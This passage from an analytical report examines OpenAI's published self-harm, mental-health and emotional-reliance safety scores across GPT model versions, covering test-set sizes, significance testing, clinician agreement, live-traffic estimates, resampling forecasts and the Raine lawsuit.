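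The design also makes results harder to repeat, because two runs of the same model can produce different conversations. Changing the simulated user could also change every score. The table lists the self-harm results for the default models.

| Model | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.845 | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
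| GPT-5.5 Instant (launch) | – | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | – | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | – | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | – | – | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | – | – | 0.911 |

In March OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 had regressed from GPT-5.2 on both kinds of self-harm test. The gap on the dynamic test was only 0.9 points. When OpenAI re-scored the models in May, the gap was 5.2 points, and GPT-5.3's replies broke policy three times as often as GPT-5.2's. In August GPT-5.3 scored 10.8 points lower than in May and fell behind the launch version of GPT-5.5, which it had beaten in May. Re-scoring produced no such reversal on the fixed test.

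Among the Instant models, the mental health evaluation left little room for improvement from the start. GPT-5.2 scored 1.000 in March, and in May GPT-5.3 did too. The Thinking models varied more, largely because of one re-scoring:

| Area | GPT-5.4 Thinking, April | GPT-5.5 Thinking, April | GPT-5.5 Thinking, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
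| Emotional reliance | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

In April, 1.9% of GPT-5.5's replies in the mental health conversations broke policy, and in July 18% did. Sol's rate is 17 points lower than the July figure but only 1 point lower than the April figure. The July comparison is fairer if the test became harder. If OpenAI instead updated GPT-5.5 in a way that made it worse, Sol mostly reversed that decline. The card contains no explanation for the increase in GPT-5.5's rate.

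### Bad replies and bad conversations

In the dynamic evaluations, not_unsafe is the share of the model's messages that don't violate policy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913 for self-harm in May, which means 8.7% of its replies violated policy. But someone in distress would want to know how likely the chatbot is to go wrong at any point in a whole conversation.

The score alone doesn't show how many conversations contained a violation. Suppose there are 100 conversations with 20 replies each, a length chosen only for illustration because OpenAI doesn't publish the real one. Of the 2,000 replies, 174 would be violations. They could all come from about 9 conversations in which every reply was bad, or from about 35 conversations with five bad replies each.

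If the violations occurred at random, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are acceptable would be 0.913 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.913²⁰ ≈ 0.16

About 84% of the conversations would then contain at least one violation. The share could be higher if the bad replies were spread more evenly across conversations than they would be by chance.

The true figure is probably between 9% and 84%, because one failure in a conversation tends to make another more likely. A model that has accepted a user's reasoning once is likely to do so again. A simulated user who has received a bad reply may press harder in the same direction.

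Because the score measures the share of replies without violations, it can improve while more users receive a bad reply. A model with a score of 0.960 would produce 80 violations in the 2,000 replies, which would affect 80 users if each came in a different conversation. The model with a score of 0.913 might concentrate its 174 violations on nine users. Which model is worse is debatable, since a single lapse that the model then corrects may do less harm than an hour of encouragement. OpenAI could settle much of this by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation.

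### What "not statistically significant" means

OpenAI often reports that a new model is comparable to its predecessor, meaning that any difference was not statistically significant. It used the exact McNemar test for the fixed tests in May 2026.

In a hypothetical test of 400 conversations about self-harm, the old model fails 40. The new model passes 12 of those but fails 20 that the old one passed, so it fails 48 in total. The other 368 conversations end the same way for both models and don't affect the result. If the two models were equally safe, each of the remaining 32 conversations would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Thirty-two coin tosses would split 20 to 12 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). That is well above the 5% threshold, so a developer could describe the new model as comparable to the old one.

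Yet it failed a fifth more often. The data are compatible with a true change anywhere from an improvement of just under 1 percentage point to a decline of almost 5 points, which would raise failures by nearly half. The two models' results differed on 32 conversations, and a decline would be statistically significant only if the split reached 23 to 9. On a set four times as large, the observed split of 20 to 12 would become 80 to 48, and p would fall to about 0.006. A non-significant result may mean that two models are equally safe or only that the test was too small to tell them apart. To show that a model is no worse, a developer would have to specify the largest decline it considers acceptable and show that the data rule out anything bigger, as drug researchers do when they test whether a new treatment is at least as good as an old one.

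The published scores indicate roughly how large OpenAI's test sets are. All the extremism scores from April to August 2026 are multiples of 1/53, so that set almost certainly contains 53 conversations. The August self-harm set must have at least 330 if OpenAI scored each model once, since two of its scores are only 0.002 apart. Some newer sets appear to be small. In August OpenAI added evaluations for users under 18. On the one for eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the two generations on any of the under-18 evaluations. Under the McNemar test, a 17-point gain could fall short of significance only if the set had fewer than 100 conversations.

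The dynamic evaluations are also harder to interpret because replies in the same conversation are not independent. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 in May and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.995, so violations were about seven times as common with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found that this difference was not significant, which could be the case if the bad replies came from only a few conversations. In the example of 100 conversations with 20 replies each, four conversations in which every reply was bad would be enough to produce the whole difference.

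Testing each model only against the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. In May, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on the fixed self-harm test and found no significant difference between their scores of 0.878 and 0.884. But OpenAI had said in March that GPT-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.936 in the same May table. GPT-5.5 failed nearly twice as often as GPT-5.2, at 12.2% against 6.4%, though OpenAI did not report a significance test for that pair.

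### From the June update to GPT-6 Astra

The June update of GPT-5.5 Instant reversed the earlier decline. In the August table, its failure rate on the fixed self-harm test was 60% lower than the launch version's, and its rate of bad replies in the dynamic evaluation was 80% lower. The fixed test included at least 330 conversations, so chance can't plausibly explain the 60% difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol then lost part of the gain. It scored 0.934 on the fixed self-harm test, almost the same as the June update, but its score in the dynamic evaluation fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of bad replies tripled. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression and released the model, noting that it had seen no such increase in its experiments with real users. Luna's dynamic score of 0.911 was also well below that of the June update. The fixed test alone would not have revealed a problem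 with either model. OpenAI's comment on the dynamic results mentions only Sol.

GPT-5.1 Instant and the August version of Sol can be compared indirectly, because each appears alongside GPT-5.3 Instant, though none of these cards includes both. On the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.3 failed 29% less often than GPT-5.1 in May, and Sol failed 57% less often than GPT-5.3 in August. Together, these results suggest that Sol's failure rate is about 70% lower than GPT-5.1's. Using the March scores instead of May's gives 64%, and the dynamic scores for May and August give 74%.

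This rough estimate is the best available for the longer trend in these tests. It assumes that the relative difference between two models stays the same when the test changes, but for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that difference varied from 17% to 61%. If OpenAI did add GPT-5.3's failures to the test between May and August, that selection also explains part of Sol's lead over GPT-5.3. Most of the improvement came with GPT-5.2 and the June update, and OpenAI's default model did worse in between.

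The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers OpenAI's next model. On the fixed tests, it replaces not_unsafe with a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic evaluations. It also reports significant gains on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals what the user may intend.

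Sol is a low baseline for self-harm evaluations. Its July version scored 0.856 in the dynamic evaluation, slightly below GPT-5.5 Thinking, and its August version scored 6.6 points below the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. Astra could improve on either version of Sol and still fail more often than the model ChatGPT's users had in July.

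## Clinicians' ratings and launch scores: GPT-5 against GPT-4o

For the October release, OpenAI used automated graders and also had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether replies from the new GPT-5 and from older models, including GPT-4o, were desirable.

### What the clinicians found

The raters belonged to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They found fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o: 39% fewer for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (in a sample of 677 responses), 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer for emotional reliance (507). The samples total 1,814, which fits OpenAI's figure of "more than 1,800", so each sample apparently includes the responses of all the models together.

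OpenAI reports neither the failure rates nor how many of the 1,814 replies came from each model. It says the clinicians compared the new model with "previous models", in the plural, so some of the replies may have come from a third model.

It is also unclear whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. Raters who know a reply came from the improved version may rate it more favorably, which is why drug trials often hide the treatment from the people assessing patients.

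OpenAI calls the conversations challenging but doesn't explain how it picked them. If it chose conversations that GPT-4o had handled badly, GPT-5 had an advantage. OpenAI also doesn't say which version of GPT-4o the clinicians rated. The overly agreeable version of late April 2025 would have been easier to beat than the earlier version that OpenAI then restored.

### Why the missing rates matter

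For self-harm, the 52% fits a fall from 40% to about 19% as well as one from 10% to 4.8%. The missing rates also determine how precise the figure is. A relative reduction depends on the ratio between two failure rates, and chance affects that ratio more when there are few bad replies to count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 315 of the 630 replies came from each model and that the ratings were independent of one another. A standard method uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

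√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n)

where a and b are the numbers of bad replies from the old and new models, and n is the number of replies from each.

If the failure rates were 40% and 19.2%, the numbers of bad replies, a and b, would be 126 and about 60, and the standard error of the log ratio would be 0.135. The ratio of the two rates is 0.48. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96 × 0.135), or about 1.30, gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.62, which corresponds to a reduction of 38% to 63%. If the rates were 10% and 4.8%, there would be only about 32 and 15 bad replies. The standard error would rise to 0.30, and the 95% interval for the reduction would widen to 13% to 73%.

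The table applies the same assumptions to all three areas. The intervals are illustrations, since OpenAI has published none.

| Area | Reported reduction | 95% interval if GPT-4o failed 40% of the time | 95% interval if GPT-4o failed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 39% | 23% to 51% | 3% increase to 64% reduction |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 38% to 63% | 13% to 73% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 24% to 56% | 8% increase to 69% reduction |

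All three improvements are well beyond what chance would explain if GPT-4o failed 40% of the time, but if it failed only 10% of the time, the mental health and emotional reliance results are compatible with no improvement.

The study's design could make these intervals narrower or wider. If both models answered the same conversations, the comparison was probably more precise, because each conversation's difficulty affected both models. If a third model supplied an equal share of the replies, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each had only 210 replies on self-harm, and the interval at the lower failure rates would run from 1% to 77%.

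### How often the clinicians agreed

OpenAI found that its expert clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which the company calls "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would have occurred even if they had decided at random.

Suppose two clinicians each reject 20 replies in 100 and choose them by lot. On average they will both reject 4 and both accept 64, so they will agree on 68 without having exercised any judgement. If they actually agree on 74, they have done only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

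kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% agreement between clinicians and 68% expected by chance, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.19, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the clinicians each reject half the replies, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.48.

| Share of replies each clinician rejects | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
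|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One third | 56% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| One fifth | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The agreement figures also give a clue to the missing rates. Two clinicians who each reject 10% of the replies can disagree about 20% of them at most, so their agreement can't be lower than 80%. OpenAI's figures are lower, so its clinicians must typically have rejected more than 10% of the replies. On a scale that researchers often use, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI used the word in that sense, agreement of 74% suggests that each clinician rejected between about a fifth and a third of the replies. If the replies were split evenly between the two models, a 52% reduction would then mean that the rate fell from roughly 28–43% for GPT-4o to 13–21% for the new GPT-5. This is a rough guess, and OpenAI may have meant "fair" in its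 everyday sense.

The estimate also depends on how OpenAI combined conflicting ratings, which it doesn't explain. If two clinicians each reject 20 replies in 100 and agree on 74, they both reject 7, and exactly one of them rejects another 26. OpenAI would count 7 undesired replies if both had to object, or 33 if one objection was enough. Requiring unanimity could therefore produce rates as low as 10% and 4.8% even if each clinician rejected far more.

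Random mistakes by clinicians, like those of an automated grader, usually make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudges 15% of good replies and 15% of bad ones, two of them will agree about 74% of the time. A true fall in failures from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, would then appear as a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of 49%. If carelessness or haste caused most of the disagreement, GPT-5's real advantage over GPT-4o may be larger than it appears in the published figures.

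But clinicians can disagree because they hold different views of good care. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended in an open letter that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by immediately telling the user that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI trains its models to continue such conversations with empathy while pointing to outside help. A clinician who agrees with the letter could reject a reply that a colleague considers ideal, without either making a mistake. More ratings would reduce the effect of random errors but not resolve that disagreement.

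### GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI had already said in August that GPT-5 reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but it gave no failure rates, sample size or description of the method. If that figure measured the same thing as the clinicians' 39% reduction, failures fell by at most about a fifth between August and October. OpenAI's automated scores showed a fall of about nine-tenths over the same period.

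OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before GPT-5 launched, gives more details about GPT-4o's performance on self-harm. The card accompanied two models that anyone can download and run. For comparison, OpenAI tested them alongside GPT-4o and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It ran all four on its standard test of disallowed content and on the newer Production Benchmarks, and reported not_unsafe scores for both tests.

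| Model | Standard test, self-harm (intent and instructions combined) | Production Benchmarks, self-harm/intent | Production Benchmarks, self-harm/instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

GPT-4o passed every conversation on the standard test, tying for first place, but failed 15% and 26.5% of conversations on the two harder sets, where it came last. OpenAI published all these scores together, so a later update to GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the gap. A reader who saw only the standard test's scores would have seen no room for improvement.

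OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model scored 1.0 on self-harm in both text and audio.

GPT-4o may rank last on the newer sets partly because of how the conversations were selected. It was ChatGPT's default model when the sets first appeared, so many of the conversations may be its own failures. Even so, the sets contain conversations about self-harm that GPT-4o handled badly and that the standard test had missed.

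### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents rely on this gap in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI. They cite the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in the older test and 73.5% in the newer one. They infer that OpenAI created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" by testing GPT-4o with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long exchanges. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted the same passage from the original complaint on the day the parents filed it.

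The 73.5% matches the figure in the gpt-oss model card, but the parents' description of the tests is partly wrong. In their complaint, they say OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single prompts and GPT-5 on conversations of several turns, but OpenAI ran both kinds of test on every model in the card. They also treat 73.5% as a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but it is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy.

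The drop from 100% to 73.5% can't be attributed to conversation length alone, because OpenAI describes the newer conversations as both longer and less straightforward than the old ones. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to test the same request at the start of a conversation and again after many messages. Its admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations supports the parents more directly on this point.

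Their central criticism holds despite these errors. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks in 2025, more than a year after it released GPT-4o, so the perfect self-harm score in GPT-4o's system card came from tests too easy to reveal the weakness. The scores don't show whether OpenAI knew about the weakness and concealed it.

In court in November 2025, OpenAI defended its release of GPT-4o by saying that the model had first passed thorough mental health testing, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also argued that the family's claims are barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. OpenAI's public statement about the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), objects that the original complaint quoted the teenager's chats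 selectively. The statement does not discuss the test scores. A model can pass thorough testing and still have the weakness that the parents describe if the tests are too easy to reveal it.

The two sides also disagree about what a safe reply is. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when the company changed them to require that it give users space to feel heard and not end the conversation. The parents consider that change itself a defect. Because not_unsafe measures compliance with OpenAI's policy, a model could score 1.000 while doing what the parents object to.

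### Clinicians and automated graders

For self-harm, the clinicians' result can be compared with automated scores for the same two models, though OpenAI never published them together. In August 2025, GPT-4o's failure rates were 15.1% for intent and 26.5% for instructions. OpenAI's addendum gives rates of 6.7% and 11% for the October version of GPT-5, reductions of 56% and 58%. Both are close to the clinicians' 52%, but the match may be partly luck because the scores come from different documents. With the November scores instead of the October ones, the reductions are 29% and 78%.

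For mental health, the clinicians' ratings are hard to reconcile with the automated grader's scores. The grader faulted 8% of the replies from the October version of GPT-5. If the clinicians had also rejected 8%, a 39% reduction would mean they had rejected only 13% of GPT-4o's replies, while the grader faulted 73% of those from the August version of GPT-5. GPT-4o would then have been far better than its successor, contrary to what OpenAI reported in August. Either the clinicians rated easier conversations than the grader did, or they rejected many of the new model's replies that the grader would have passed.

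The reason to ask clinicians is that an experienced psychiatrist may notice when a reply meets every requirement in OpenAI's written guide but would still frighten a paranoid patient. OpenAI could find out how often this happens by having the clinicians and the grader judge the same replies and publishing the cases where they disagree. Instead, it has described the clinicians' verdict as "qualitative feedback" that is consistent with its other results.

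OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but members of the same network wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts and advised the company on its approach. Some may have done this work and also rated the models' responses. A clinician who helped define a good reply is likely to approve of a model trained to give it.

Both methods also depend on conversations that OpenAI chose, and neither measures what happens to the user afterwards. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months and, according to his parents, exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it at the peak. A clinician judging individual replies can reject a dangerous one but may have no reason to object to a warm, sensible one that draws someone further from their family.

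## Estimates from live ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's estimates from live traffic are based on what people typed into ChatGPT, whereas its graders and clinicians judged conversations that OpenAI chose. The estimates are therefore the most direct evidence of whether crisis failures are becoming rarer for users, but they are hard to make because almost none of the traffic involves a crisis.

### Finding the relevant conversations

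The estimate takes two steps. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picks out the few conversations that show signs of distress, and a grader then judges the replies in them. The October 2025 announcement included OpenAI's first estimates of how common such conversations are:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
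| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users show signs in more than one area, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but journalists were still using them ten months later. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. This is higher than Platformer's 1.2 million only because ChatGPT's audience had grown, so it is not evidence that the share of users in distress stayed the same.

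Because messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts are rare, a classifier's mistakes can greatly distort estimates of how common they are. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% implies 500 such messages in a million. If the classifier found 400 of them but also flagged one in every thousand of the other messages, it would add about 1,000 false alarms. Only 29% of the flagged messages would be relevant, and the flagged share would be 0.14%, almost three times the true share. Halving the false alarms would lower the flagged share to 0.09% without any change in what users wrote.

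OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find enough of the unsafe conversations.

False alarms also lower the measured failure rate. If 40 of the 400 relevant messages receive a bad reply and none of the 1,000 false alarms do, the measured rate is 40 in 1,400, or 2.9%. With half as many false alarms, it would be 4.4%. This effect cancels out in a before-and-after comparison only if the developer uses the same classifier both times and the mix of messages stays similar.

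### The claimed reductions

OpenAI claimed reductions of 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It based these figures on at most 24 days of traffic from the new version.

OpenAI counted every response that did "not fully comply" with its taxonomies, a strict standard that could include a kind and harmless reply that leaves out a recommended step. The reductions therefore don't show how much the most dangerous replies declined. For psychosis and mania, the company also limited the claim to "challenging conversations" within recent traffic, without explaining how it identified them.

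As on the test sets, grading errors can hide part of an improvement, and when failures are rare, even a small, constant error can hide a substantial part. Suppose the true failure rate falls by 65%, from 2.0% to 0.7%, and false failures add 0.5 percentage points to the measured rate both times. The measured rate then falls from 2.5% to 1.2%, a reduction of 52%, which is a fifth smaller than the true one.

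Failures that the classifier never detects have a different effect, because they are missing from both the old rate and the new one. For example, the August version might have given 100 bad replies in conversations the classifier recognised and another 100 in conversations it missed, perhaps because the users hinted at their plans in slang or a poem. If the update cut the detected failures to 35 and left the others unchanged, OpenAI would report a 65% fall, but the total would have fallen by about a third, from 200 to 135.

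This possibility is realistic because OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to track it after release. Its classifier is likely to find, and its model to handle well, the signs of distress that the company has described best. OpenAI could test for this by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag, although they would have to read a great many because these conditions are so rare.

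### A safer model or a safer product

OpenAI attributes the reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", but the other two reductions to the update alone. Around the same time, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines, added break reminders in long sessions, and began re-routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

Routing can lower a failure rate even if no model improves. Suppose half of all conversations about suicide go to an older model that fails 10% of the time and half go to the default model, which fails 4% of the time. The overall failure rate is 7%. If the company sends all of them to the default model, the rate drops to 4%, a reduction of 43%. To reach an overall reduction of 65%, the default model's failure rate would then only have to fall from 4% to 2.45%, a reduction of less than 40%.

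OpenAI hasn't published how much of the fall came from routing. It's unclear whether routing affected the figure, since the announcement refers to responses from "our models" but gives a single version of GPT-5 as the baseline. Either way, the self-harm figure describes ChatGPT as a product and can't be read as the difference between two generations of the model. The product's failure rate is more relevant to someone who uses ChatGPT, but a company that builds its own app on the same model would not get ChatGPT's routing.

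The comparison is also between two different periods, and users' behaviour varies from week to week. Williams and colleagues (2026) tracked the weekly rate of undesired behaviour in live traffic for several of OpenAI's Thinking models. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from that model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI had also adjusted the models' instructions while they were in service, so not all of the weekly variation came from users. Still, a fall between August and October could partly reflect who was using ChatGPT and what they were asking.

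### A/B tests

An A/B test avoids this problem. The company randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one during the same weeks, so changes in season, news or audience affect both groups equally.

In November 2025, OpenAI reported early results from such tests with GPT-5.1. The table shows them alongside the changes on the Production Benchmarks from the same document. The baseline for GPT-5.1 Instant is the October version of GPT-5, and the baseline for GPT-5.1 Thinking is GPT-5 Thinking.

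| Area and model | Production Benchmarks | A/B test | Confidence in the A/B result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | worse | slightly better | low |
| Mental health, Thinking | better | slightly better | low |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | worse | worse | low |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | worse | better | high |
| Self-harm, Instant | slightly better | no change | low |
| Self-harm, Thinking | level on intent, worse on instructions | better | low |

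OpenAI had high statistical confidence in only one of the six results, and that one contradicted the benchmark. The company cautioned that the tests were small and had wide error bars. That caution seems justified, because GPT-5.1 Thinking's apparent improvement in handling self-harm almost disappeared in the larger sample that Williams and colleagues later examined, where unsafe replies fell only from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

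The error bars are so wide because even a large test produces few failures. In an A/B test with a million messages in each group, about 500 messages per group would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the old model answered 2% of these badly, it would produce 10 bad replies, and a new model that was twice as bad would produce about 20. But even if the models were equally safe, 30 failures would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, by the coin-toss reasoning of the McNemar test. A developer could therefore correctly report that a doubling in failures was not statistically significant.

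In March 2026, after GPT-5.3 Instant had done worse than its predecessor on both kinds of self-harm test, OpenAI wrote that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments. In May, it reported the same for GPT-5.5 Instant, and also for mental health and emotional reliance. Both times it promised to investigate why its offline and online results differed. It published no rates, sample sizes or margins of error with either statement, so readers can't tell whether the experiments could have detected a moderate increase. The offline and online results disagreed in the same way for GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

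Offline tests and online experiments can also give different results without either being wrong. The offline tests leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards, which may protect people in an online experiment. A model may also get worse only in the very long, difficult conversations that fill the hard test sets. These conversations have little effect on an average over all users, but the people having them may be in the greatest danger.

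### Replaying recent conversations

With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI introduced resampling, a way to estimate before release how often a model will fail in live use. OpenAI takes a representative sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and runs a grader over the results. Unlike the Production Benchmarks, resampling uses ordinary traffic, in which nearly every reply is harmless.

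OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the results as percentages of acceptable outputs. For self-harm, the figure was 99.9964% for GPT-5.2 and 99.9973% for GPT-5.4, equivalent to a fall from 3.6 to 2.7 failures per 100,000 replies, or 25%. Mental health failures were expected to halve, and emotional reliance failures were expected to fall by 41%.

After the release, Williams and colleagues checked the method against about 700,000 real conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. By then they had improved the procedure, and they made new forecasts before looking at the outcome. All figures in the table are failures per 100,000 replies.

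| Area | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.4 forecast, March card | GPT-5.2 in live traffic, June paper | GPT-5.4 revised forecast, June paper | GPT-5.4 in live traffic, June paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Both forecasts pointed to fewer failures in mental health and emotional reliance. But in live traffic, the mental health failure rate rose by about half, and the emotional reliance rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level. The simulated conversations had been just as misleading. In that test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 broke policy on emotional reliance about two-thirds less often than GPT-5.2.

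Chance doesn't explain the increase in emotional reliance. A rate of 32.1 per 100,000 corresponds to about 225 bad replies in a sample of 700,000, and a count that large has a margin of error of only about 13%. The mental health increase is less certain because it is based on about 36 replies.

The self-harm rate, by contrast, fell at every step in Williams and colleagues' full series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4: 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000. This is the longest series OpenAI has published from live traffic. But the last value is based on only about 26 unsafe replies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been no safer than GPT-5.2. The category also covers only unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, so a reply that overlooks a user's despair would not necessarily count.

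It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 encouraged more dependence or received more conversations in which this could happen. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT a month before the March sample, and some people attached to that model may have moved to GPT-5.4. This is only a guess, which OpenAI could test by having GPT-5.2 answer the same March conversations and comparing the rates.

### The errors in resampling

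The method's typical error is large compared with the changes it is meant to detect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce an estimate of about 15 or 7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The 25% reduction forecast for self-harm in the March card was well within the typical error.

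Researchers can find one source of error by having a model replay its own conversations. If GPT-5.4 rewrites the last reply in its past conversations, the failure rate should match the real one, and any gap must come from the simulation or from chance. When OpenAI ran this check for the GPT-5.5 card in April, it found differences and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. OpenAI called the procedure experimental. The card shows the GPT-5.5 estimates in a chart and gives a number in the text only for harassment, about 0.056% of replies.

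Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently, and expect better engineering to reduce them. The method has a more basic limitation, which is that the new model writes only one reply, as in the Production Benchmarks. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

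The sample also includes only people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and apps built on OpenAI's models. Someone who wants to talk about suicide in private might well choose a Temporary Chat. All the results are for Thinking models, not the default model.

Readers also cannot combine these rates with the prevalence estimates to work out how often ChatGPT fails someone in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 in 100,000, showed heightened emotional attachment. GPT-5.4's failure rate for emotional reliance was 32.1 per 100,000 replies. If the two figures were comparable, the model would have failed more often than the situation arose, so they must reflect different definitions, users or periods.

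Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. Across all the behaviours tested, they could identify the better of two models from the public conversations 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

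### Safeguards outside the model

In May 2026 OpenAI published before-and-after figures for safety summaries, a ChatGPT feature that works across conversations. The summaries are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious risk. If a user describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks an ordinary-sounding question about medication on Thursday, the note can help ChatGPT treat the question as a possible sign of danger.

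These changes led to the 39% gain in safe responses to suicide and self-harm across separate conversations. OpenAI reported a 52% gain for harm to others. Both results compare two versions of a safeguard on the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the notes more carefully, and the figures don't separate the effect of the training from that of the notes.

These percentages come from internal tests on difficult cases, not from live traffic, and without starting rates they don't show what share of the failures disappeared. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a crisis, though the company found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the notes.

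Some safeguards don't affect the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions the parental controls the company introduced in September 2025 and announces a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (October 2026) covers a report that this kind of protection had not worked as intended. Measures based on the share of bad replies would not record a missed alert, even though it is a failure of the product.

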